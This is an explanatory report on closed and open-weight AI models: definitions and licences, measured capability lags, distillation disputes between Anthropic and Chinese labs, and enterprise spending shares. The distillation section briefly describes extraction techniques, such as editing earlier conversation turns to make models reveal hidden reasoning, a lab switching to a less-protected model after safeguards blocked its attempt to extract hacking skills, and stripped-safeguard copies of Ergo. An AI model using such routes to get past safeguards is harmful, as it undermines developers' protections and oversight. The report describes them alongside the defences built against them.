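# Closed and Open-Weight AI Models: Who Earns, Who Builds, and What It Means for Oversight

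## What do "closed", "open-weight" and "open-source" mean?

The developer of a closed model, such as Claude from the American company Anthropic, keeps the model on its own computers and sells access to it. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download them and run the model elsewhere. Far fewer developers also publish the training data and code. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves the term "open-source AI" for releases of roughly this kind.

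Many people believe that closed models earn most of the money while open ones support research and the wider ecosystem, much as proprietary software and Linux, the freely shared operating system, once divided computing between them. This division also matters for oversight, because a developer can cut off a customer but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. People who argue about this often mean quite different things by "open", and defining the terms resolves some of the disagreement.

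### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text, split into tokens (short words or parts of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers inside that calculation, and the architecture determines what is multiplied by what, and in which order. Amazon's model Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, and its smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes, according to *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026). That is a little over half a byte per weight.

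Training sets these numbers. The developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next token in a passage of text, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Computers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Further training on example conversations and tasks with checkable answers teaches the model to follow instructions. People can learn almost nothing from the weights just by reading them.

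Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed while the model produces a token, adds it to the text, and computes the next one. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its weights for each token, but all of them have to be in memory, so it needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of new examples, such as a law firm's past contracts. This changes the weights, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost, and the result is called a derivative.

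Most businesses never work with any of this directly. They use an API, a paid interface through which their software sends text to a model on someone else's computers and gets text back. They pay by the token. For example, Amazon's cloud service charges $1 per million tokens sent to Ergo and $3 per million tokens returned.

### From an app to a full release

Someone who uses a model only through an app has the least access to it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes the process that produces a chat app's answers as a hidden procedure. The company may add its own instructions to the user's question, filter the answer, search the web, or pass the question between several models. The user sees only the final text and cannot tell how much of it came from the model. The user also cannot alter the model, run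 it privately, or stop the company from replacing it.

An API gives customers somewhat more control. They can often pick a dated version and adjust how randomly the model chooses each token. Some developers have also sold fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the tuned weights. The model is still closed, and its owner decides how long each version stays available. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 kept the same names between March and June 2023, but their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions tested, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

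Michaelov and colleagues count a model as open-weight if the developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model. A user who downloads these files can examine the activity inside the model, see the exact probability of each possible answer, fine-tune the model without asking permission, and keep using the same version for as long as they have the files.

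Such a user can also run the model with no outside connection. This matters to some European firms because Amazon's cloud offers Ergo in its Frankfurt and Zurich regions only through worldwide routing. Requests may therefore travel to data centres anywhere, so a company that must process its data inside the EU would have to host the model itself. Hosting a model does not always require a server room. Meta's large open-weight model runs on two top-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

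Many people who use open-weight models never download them. They pay for access through an API, as they would with a closed model, but they can choose which company hosts the model. Meta lists seven platforms that served Muse Spark Open on the day it came out, and a customer who is unhappy with one can move to another without changing models.

Open weights let users modify a model but not rebuild it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data. If the developer releases these too, an outsider can search the training text for a given passage, or remove a category of data and train the model again. Training a large model is expensive, and even the original developers have trouble repeating a run exactly, so the realistic aim is a near equivalent.

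A model can also move along this range. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 only through its own platform, so the model was in practice closed until Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

### The definition of open-source AI, and the quarrel over data

The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition takes four freedoms from free software: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Nobody can study or modify a system without the right materials, so developers must also provide the parameters and the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data. They must also provide "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially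 equivalent system".

The data information a developer must release ranges from the data itself to a description of it, depending on what the law allows. The developer must share any data that anyone may copy and reshare. For other data that is public or for sale, the developer must say where to get it. For data that nobody may pass on, such as patient records, a detailed description is enough if it would let a hospital, for instance, assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

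Critics from the free-software movement think this concedes the main point. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objects that the public cannot reproduce the science behind a system if its makers may withhold the training sets. In Kühn's account, the initiative saw no use in a definition that no existing system could meet, so it adjusted the definition to fit existing systems. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, argues more bluntly that a neural network's training data is its source code. Kooyman, of the Free Software Foundation, argued in slides from 2025 that training data should be free so that users can retrain a model from scratch, not merely add to it.

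The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that the comparison with source code fails. Programmers write Linux line by line, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working program from those lines. A model picks up its behaviour in training, and people who want to change it normally start from the weights rather than edit the data and train again.

There is also a legal argument against requiring the training data itself, and it seems the stronger of the two. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* gives the example of the Pile, the dataset used to train a very open family of research models called Pythia. The Pile went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, though sharing it appears to be lawful in Japan. If the definition required the data itself, it would be unclear whether Pythia stopped being open-source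 that day, and whether it did so everywhere or only outside Japan. Such a rule would also exclude almost all medical models.

The initiative therefore has the better case on modification, but the critics have the better case on study, because even a careful description of a dataset does not let anyone search it for a leaked exam question or a private letter. Schneier overstates the problem when he complains that the definition permits secret "mechanisms", since developers must publish the complete training code. But when the data cannot be shared, outsiders have to take the description on trust.

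Volunteers tested the definition on real models before its release. Pythia, Google's older T5, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, passed. Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The initiative describes these results as part of the drafting process and does not certify models, so no official list of open-source AI exists.

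For the most prominent releases, this dispute makes little practical difference, because they fail to meet even the milder rule. In August 2026 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reviewed sixteen notable open releases and reported in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that none includes the data recipe that the definition asks for. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it easier to believe. The presentation is a little confusing, though, because the ten criteria printed beside the finding come from the initiative's older definition for software, which has no clause on training data. The data requirement comes from the AI definition. Some full releases do exist. In the same report, Mozilla's technology chief praises a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code together.

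### What the licences permit

What the licence allows is a separate question from whether the contents are complete. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence that the initiative approves for software, but this does not make them open-source AI. Other developers write their own terms, which can restrict how their models are used.

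Ergo's licence lets most users use the model commercially, fine-tune it, pass it on and sell it without crediting Amazon. A company that offers Ergo to others through an API needs a separate contract with Amazon if its corporate group's total revenue exceeded $20 million over twelve months. Every user must accept a list of forbidden uses and may not deliberately bypass the model's safeguards. Cornelißen notes that the licence has no rule on whether Ergo's output may be used to train other models.

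Moonshot has tightened its licence terms. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covered Kimi K2, required firms to display the name "Kimi K2" in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. It was otherwise a standard permissive licence, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, calls the modification "janky". Kimi K3's terms instead require anyone with more than $20 million in *yearly* revenue to reach an agreement with Moonshot before reselling the model as a cloud service. The blog Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

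Amazon and Moonshot use the same figure, and both apply it to companies that would compete with them in hosting. The terms barely affect a firm that runs the model for its own purposes. Still, even without considering data, terms like these fail the Open Source Initiative's first freedom, use for any purpose without permission. Restrictions meant to prevent harm fail it too. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that the Free Software Foundation calls licences that rule out harmful applications nonfree and unethical.

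It is doubtful how far any of these conditions bind users. A large cloud company with lawyers will respect the revenue clause, but an anonymous user with a copy of the weights has little reason to. Ergo came out on 1 December 2026, and by the next day people were sharing versions without its safeguards on Hugging Face, the main website for distributing model files.

### Who releases what in December 2026

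The labels apply to individual models rather than to companies. Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark Open under its own licence, with what it calls "limited commercial terms". It also publishes the weights of the smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (Constellation Research, *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*). It keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but not those of Qwen4-Max (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*).

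In the comparison that accompanied Ergo's launch, Amazon (2026) sorts most of the other current models the same way as the table below. The closed models in that comparison generally score higher, though not on every test.

| Model | Developer | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic (US) | Access through an app or API |
| GPT | OpenAI (US) | Access through an app or API |
| Gemini | Google (US) | Access through an app or API |
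| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba (China) | Access only, no weights |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Weights |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | Weights, under Amazon's own licence |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | Weights, under Meta's own licence |
| Beam | Reflection AI (US) | Weights |
| Olmo | Allen Institute for AI (US) | Weights, training data and code |
| Apertus | Public consortium (Switzerland) | Weights, training data and code |

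## How far behind are open-weight models, and why does the gap persist?

On widely used public tests, the leading open-weight models of 2026 have matched closed models that were two to six months old. On tests whose questions stay private, the gap has appeared to be eight to ten months. Neither figure counts models that the big laboratories have trained but not yet released. The gap has been surprisingly durable. Closed developers have far more money but have not pulled away for good, and open-weight developers have never taken a lasting lead.

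### How to count the lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model's developer published its weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) calculates this lag using the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to place models from different years on one scale.

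Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on that index. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. No open-weight model had done better by 3 December, 29 days later, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368. Amazon's Ergo scored 323. Its weights came out on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached that level.

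The lag therefore rises by one day every day and drops when a better open-weight model appears. A figure from release day captures the lag at a low point, so the average over the whole year will be higher. The figure also measures only the age of the closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched. Nobody yet knows how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on that day | Closed model it had matched |
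|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

Raschka names the closed model for the last two rows. The other three names are inferences. In each case, counting back the stated number of days gives the exact release date of an OpenAI model.

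Small choices in the rule can change the measured gap. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 eleven days before it published the weights, so the gap is 84 days if measured to the launch and 95 if measured to the publication of the weights. The publication date is the right one for studying what people can download, while the launch date is better for studying how quickly Moonshot's engineers caught up.

### Other measures

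The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single Capabilities Index. Using data to October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, roughly the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. Its later figure, for the period since January 2026, is four months and 8 points, roughly the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

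The extra month is too small a difference to mean much. Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2.6, in April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Because K2.6 scores above GPT-5, the backward-looking rule pairs it with a later model such as Gemini 3 Pro, for a lag of about five months. If K2.6 had scored two points less, the rule would have paired it with GPT-5, for a lag of more than eight months. Epoch's range of plausible scores for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the uncertainty in one model's score can change the lag by several months. Averaging over many models and dates helps, but probably not enough to tell three months from four.

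Another analysis, which predates Kimi K3, measures the gap separately on each of 17 benchmarks. It sets a series of thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and records when a closed model and then an open-weight model first crossed each one, giving about 110 lags. The recent gap is four to six months on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. In both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has been wider since. Few benchmarks test every important model, so the analysts had to judge in each case whether an untested model had probably crossed the threshold first.

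Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) use a third method in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that a fixed set of tests cannot cover several years, because developers improve on every benchmark until it no longer separates good models from better ones. They therefore divide the history into the eras of early scaling, reasoning (models that work through a problem at length before answering), and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), and use different tests for each. For each era, they measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model.

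The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched it 8.5 months later. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era and call the trend "remarkably consistent". Three eras are weak evidence for such a trend. The fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 is close to a halving, but the fall to six months is less than a third. The time taken to match an era's first model is also a poor measure of the distance to the newest one. By the time DeepSeek had matched o1-preview, Google and OpenAI had moved on to Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

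### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. Raschka's 130 days start at the release of o1-preview, so on the Progress Index the original R1 had caught up with that model by January 2025, four months later. On the reasoning tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, the same R1 was still 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with the May update, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

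The two measures also differ on Kimi K3, but in the opposite direction. It only matched GPT-5.5 on the Progress Index at release, but it beat the newer Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's tests for agents.

Cloutier and colleagues do not seem to put much trust in that last result, since they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. They give some credit to Anthropic's software around the model, but they mostly blame the benchmarks, especially public ones, because a developer can raise its score by training on practice tasks that closely resemble the test. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls public benchmarks "a very poor measure of model capability". Artzi works for Google DeepMind but also depends on open-weight models for research as a Cornell professor, and so has interests on both sides.

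If open developers train towards public tests more than closed developers do, open-weight models should lag further behind on private tests, and they do. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap on private tests is almost twice the gap on public ones. Some of that difference may be an artefact. People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to the model's own developer, so they use other companies that host the model, and a badly configured host can lower its scores. Closed developers also sometimes have access to private test material. OpenAI, for example, had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Both flaws make the gap look longer than it is, so eight to ten months is better read as an upper estimate for that period than as the true gap.

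The measured gap also depends on how hard the test is. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares several models on two editions of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Cognition sells a coding agent and trained its own model, SWE-2, from Kimi K3's weights, so it has no reason to make K3 look bad, except perhaps to make its own improvements look larger. On edition 2.1, Kimi K3 scores 88.3% and Fable 5.1 scores 91.4%. On the harder edition 4, K3 scores 21.5% and Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%. When every strong model gets about nine tasks in ten right, the test can show little difference between them, so an index with many such tests will show a small gap even if the true gap is large.

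Developers also have models that nobody outside can use, and Raschka warns that they may have reached these scores earlier in private. SemiAnalysis counts 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If Anthropic finished training Mythos, the restricted model behind Fable, in mid-February 2026, Fable 5 came out 114 days later. Adding that delay to Ergo's lag gives about nine and a half months between Anthropic having this level of ability in-house and Amazon releasing Ergo's weights. This is a rough estimate, because Amazon also had Ergo for some time before publishing it. The correct adjustment is the difference between the two delays, but open developers rarely disclose theirs.

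### What followers gain from cheaper training and published methods

A developer that follows can match an earlier model with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 21 septillion arithmetic operations (21 followed by 24 zeros) to train GPT-4, which scored 126 on the index in March 2023. Moonshot used a little over a quarter as many to train Kimi K2.5, a January 2026 model that scored 148. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and took about eleven times as much computation as K2.5, though Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's computation speculative.

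The savings in these figures come from better methods and data. The figures count operations, not dollars, so they do not reflect any fall in chip prices. They also leave out other developers' computation, so if Moonshot trained K2.5 partly on answers from another developer's stronger model, K2.5's total does not include the computation used to train that model.

Open developers can also catch up by spending. According to Epoch AI, Meta used about 38 septillion operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. The model came within 71 days of the closed frontier. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama with about an eleventh of the computation.

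Much of the know-how is public or becomes public. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and releases a product, and its rivals then work out what it did and copy it. When OpenAI released o1-preview, competitors learned that training a model to reason at length was worth the money. Knowing this is valuable even without knowing OpenAI's method, because it saves competitors from spending money on approaches that fail.

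Methods also travel from open publications into closed laboratories, though how far is harder to establish. Three cases show the range of evidence:

- The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, came from a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI put the word into the name of its models: the T in GPT stands for "transformer". This case is beyond dispute.
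- Direct preference optimisation is a simple way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published it in 2023 and tested it partly on Pythia, the open research models. OpenAI later offered the method to customers who wanted to fine-tune its models. Whether OpenAI trained its own flagship models this way is a matter of inference.
- FlashAttention is free code from Dao and colleagues, first published in 2022, that speeds up a central step of the transformer by moving less data around the chip. Closed laboratories very probably use it or something descended from it, since the savings are large and the code is there for the taking. But they do not publish their training code, so this too is inference.

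Open developers do not overtake closed ones partly because a closed laboratory can read everything they publish and apply it with more computing power, while keeping its own improvements secret. In March 2026 the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that open models might win on absolute performance after a scientific breakthrough, but only if it were "somehow kept hidden from the leading labs". A developer that publishes its methods as well as its weights can hardly keep a breakthrough hidden.

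### Distillation

Distillation is a more direct way to catch up. A developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model and trains a weaker model to reproduce the answers. Closed developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model through false accounts, in violation of its terms of service.

The most useful training material is the text in which the model works through a problem before answering, because the student model then learns the steps as well as the result. For this reason, Anthropic shows customers a summary of the reasoning and withholds the original. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that, in the company's own test, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 71.8% when trained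 only on the summaries. Withholding the full reasoning therefore makes the copy worse, but a competitor can still get a useful model from the summaries.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese developer MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the list had grown to seven Chinese laboratories and the numbers were much larger.

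| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The rows cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. DeepSeek's total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. According to Anthropic, the other two companies used intermediaries. It says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, while MiniMax set up a resale service behind a shell company and apparently used it to collect its customers' exchanges with American models.

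Anthropic reports that Moonshot silently passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and showed the customers Claude's answers as Kimi's. If that is right, some measurements of how far Kimi lags may be unreliable, because people who tested it through Moonshot's service at the time may have been testing Claude. People who run the published weights on their own machines do not have this problem.

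In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the amount of data distillers harvest had fallen by around 90 to 99 percent. The company uses automated classifiers to look for and block attempts to extract reasoning. Investigators try to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that they can ban the whole group at once. New API accounts can no longer alter earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a common way to trick recent models into revealing their reasoning. Some users also have to prove who they are.

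These measures cost Anthropic money. 许 reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic and now charges for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. OpenAI faces the same problem, and its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, outlines a mix of training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

The drop of 90 to 99 percent deserves some caution because a company can count only the extraction it detects, and the remaining distillers may be the best at hiding. Distillers can also switch to other models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose protections Zhipu's staff judged weaker.

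Chen and Zhang (2026) asked Alibaba for comment in June for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, but had received none by publication. They quote Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who calls distillation a common technique across the industry and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer Anthropic's complaint, because Anthropic says the same and objects to the false accounts. Neither Tian nor Anthropic is a neutral source, since SenseTime appeared on Anthropic's list three months later and Anthropic competes with all seven companies.

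Even if every allegation is correct, it is unclear how much distillation contributes to the short lag. US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation in September, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured its overall role. Artzi mentions that some people doubt the accusations because of the timeline.

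Anthropic says Alibaba used transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But according to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Plus only eleven days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and before Opus 4.7 existed. That left very little time to collect transcripts and train a large model on them. Later Qwen 3.5 models could have used the transcripts, and the claim is much more plausible for Qwen 3.7.

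Llama 3.1 is another reason for doubt, because Meta used a great deal of computation to get within 71 days of the frontier in 2024, before any of the campaigns that Anthropic describes. A short lag therefore does not require illicit copying, though copying may well be how companies with less computing power achieve one. If distillation has been the main reason for the short lag, the October defences should cause Chinese models trained after October 2026 to fall further behind, unless their developers find a model that is easier to distil. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too early to test this.

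### What the leaders keep

The main advantage of the closed laboratories is money, which now buys training environments where models learn much of their skill by trial and error. Each environment simulates a workplace, such as a copy of a company's software with a fault in it. The model attempts a task there, and a program scores the result. Interconnects argues that these environments make distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, less rewarding. Competitors could once get everything they needed for training by saving a chatbot's answers, but watching a coding agent's actions doesn't show them the thousands of environments and prompts in which it learned to act that way.

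Lambert expects the gap to grow as models move into law, medicine and other specialised work. Much of the material for training a model to program is on the public web, and tests can check whether the code runs. Hospital and law-firm records are private, and getting access to them takes contracts and a lot of money. Frontier progress also comes increasingly from many small improvements in infrastructure and data, which favours organisations that can employ enough people to make them. Chinese developers also keep complaining about a shortage of chips.

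A closed lab's training environments may leak indirectly, when competitors use its models to build their own. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and advance its research on architectures. A closed model that is good at AI research can help competitors catch up with its maker, as long as the maker sells access to it.

Withholding a model from the public prevents competitors from distilling it. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are closed to the general public. When a laboratory keeps its best model for its own researchers, the real lag grows without changing the published lag.

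### Has the gap grown?

In March 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that open models had been 6 to 18 months behind closed ones throughout their history, and that the gap was "more likely to grow than shrink". He gave no method for the range, which is longer than nearly every measured figure. Much of the difference probably comes from his belief that the best improvements in closed models "feel totally unmeasured on public benchmarks".

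Lambert's forecast has done badly so far on the measured lag. The two flagship Kimi models released since then arrived 95 and 64 days behind, both closer than DeepSeek-R1, and the second has the shortest lag on Raschka's list. Ergo's lag of 175 days is the longest, but Ergo is not the best open-weight model, and its lag mostly shows that American open developers trail Chinese ones by about three months. The rise in Epoch AI's average from three months to four fits the forecast, but it is small, and the newer average starts in January, before Lambert wrote.

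The wider gap on private benchmarks fits Lambert's forecast better, but most of that widening had already happened by March, so Lambert was partly describing an existing trend. Nobody has repeated the analysis with Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro included.

Lambert could also be right about the gap in ability but wrong about the gap in time. If closed models improve faster than before, an open developer can stay three months behind while the gap in ability grows. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag was equivalent to 31 points on the Progress Index. The 45-point gap between Ergo and Fable 5.2 was equivalent to almost six months.

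The best evidence for Lambert's view comes from long, difficult tasks. In Cognition's figures for Terminal-Bench 4, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each complete more than half the tasks, while Kimi K3 completes about a fifth. Further training by Cognition raised Kimi K3's score only to 27.3%. A single table from September cannot show that the gap is growing, and Kimi K3 was already two months old by then. The results also don't divide neatly between closed and open models. Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of everyone else on this test, including xAI, whose closed model Grok 4.6 scores 20.3%, slightly below Kimi K3.

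## Why do businesses pay for closed models?

In September 2026, open-weight models handled 19% of the tokens that American businesses bought but earned only 4% of the money, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report by a Silicon Valley venture-capital firm. Menlo commissioned a survey of about 400 decision-makers who together controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending. 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that open-weight models cost these businesses about $0.13 per million tokens on average and closed models about $0.70.

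The difference in price explains the gap between the two shares. Of every 100 million tokens, 19 million go to open-weight models and cost 19 × $0.13, or $2.47. The other 81 million cost 81 × $0.70, or $56.70. Open-weight models therefore account for $2.47 of the $59.17 spent, or 4.2%.

A year earlier, open-weight models had 11% of tokens and 6% of spending. Their share of spending then fell even though their share of tokens rose to 19%. 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) reports that the average open-weight price had dropped from $0.45. At the old price, 19% of tokens would have brought in about 13% of spending.

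American businesses spend 89% of their open-weight model budget on Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi alone accounts for 61%, followed by DeepSeek with 15% and Zhipu's GLM with 11%. Meta's Llama, the most popular Western family, accounts for 7%. Since open-weight models make up only 4% of what businesses spend on models, Llama's share is less than a third of a cent of every dollar.

### Can Menlo's figures be trusted?

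Menlo has invested in Anthropic, whose share of business spending on APIs rose from 40% to 55% in these figures. Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of closed and open-weight models through one API. The two investments give Menlo somewhat different incentives, since OpenRouter benefits when customers use many models.

Other data also suggest that open-weight models receive a small share of spending. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, routes its customers' requests to many developers' models. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens but under 4% of spending in June 2026. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 very large companies for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and found an "emerging oligopoly" of providers, as they report in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected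 winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenRouter.

The dollar totals are less certain. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive $122.7 billion a year from businesses, 69% of all enterprise spending on deployed AI. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $67 billion a year, and that OpenAI's annualised revenue was closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion widely reported earlier. Together, the two companies' revenue comes to about $117 billion a year from all customers, including the many people who pay for ChatGPT privately.

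Google's sales would fill some of the gap, and so would Anthropic's growth, because revenue that rises 45% in a quarter is higher in September than the quarter's average. Even so, Menlo's total looks a little high. This makes little difference to the open-weight share, which would be only 8% even if Menlo had counted twice the actual closed spending.

Estimates of the whole market vary far more than this. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for 2025, from Menlo's $37 billion for American businesses to $1.478 trillion for worldwide spending on AI of all kinds. Menlo's estimates of market share are more useful than its estimates of total spending.

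### Cheaper models with higher scores

Better performance alone could explain why businesses pay more for closed models. Nagle and Yue (2025) tested this in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They combined OpenRouter's daily usage and prices from May to September 2025 with scores from Artificial Analysis and from LMArena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers.

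Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue. In the summer they cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open-weight models. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, open-weight models averaged 89.6% of the closed models' score.

Competition between hosts accounts for much of the price gap. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, and each could undercut the others. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five outlets sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it.

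Nagle and Yue say an open-weight model "dominates" a closed one in a given week if it scores higher on a benchmark and costs less. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B dominated OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It scored 75% against 67% on GPQA and 52% against 46% on a programming test, and it cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. Across models with enough data, customers used open-weight ones 63% to 88% less than closed ones with similar prices and scores.

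To estimate what this costs, Nagle and Yue moved all the tokens from each dominated closed model to an open-weight model that dominated it, then recalculated the bill. When several open-weight models qualified, they tried choosing the best performer, the cheapest, and the best value. They repeated the calculation with four benchmarks. Customers would have saved between 57.4% and 80.0% of OpenRouter's revenue over 14 weeks, with a median of 70.6%, and the average benchmark score would have risen.

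Finally, to extend this to the whole market, Nagle and Yue started with an estimate of API spending in the first half of 2025 from Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025). Assuming exponential growth, they projected spending of $35.1 billion for the full year. Multiplying that by 70.6% gives $24.8 billion in forgone savings.

That figure is probably too high. Menlo's 2026 report puts *all* enterprise spending on deployed generative AI in 2025 at $33 billion, including $19 billion on applications. This leaves $14 billion for everything else, and 70.6% of that is just under $10 billion. Menlo's count may leave out some API use, but the omission would have to be very large to account for the difference.

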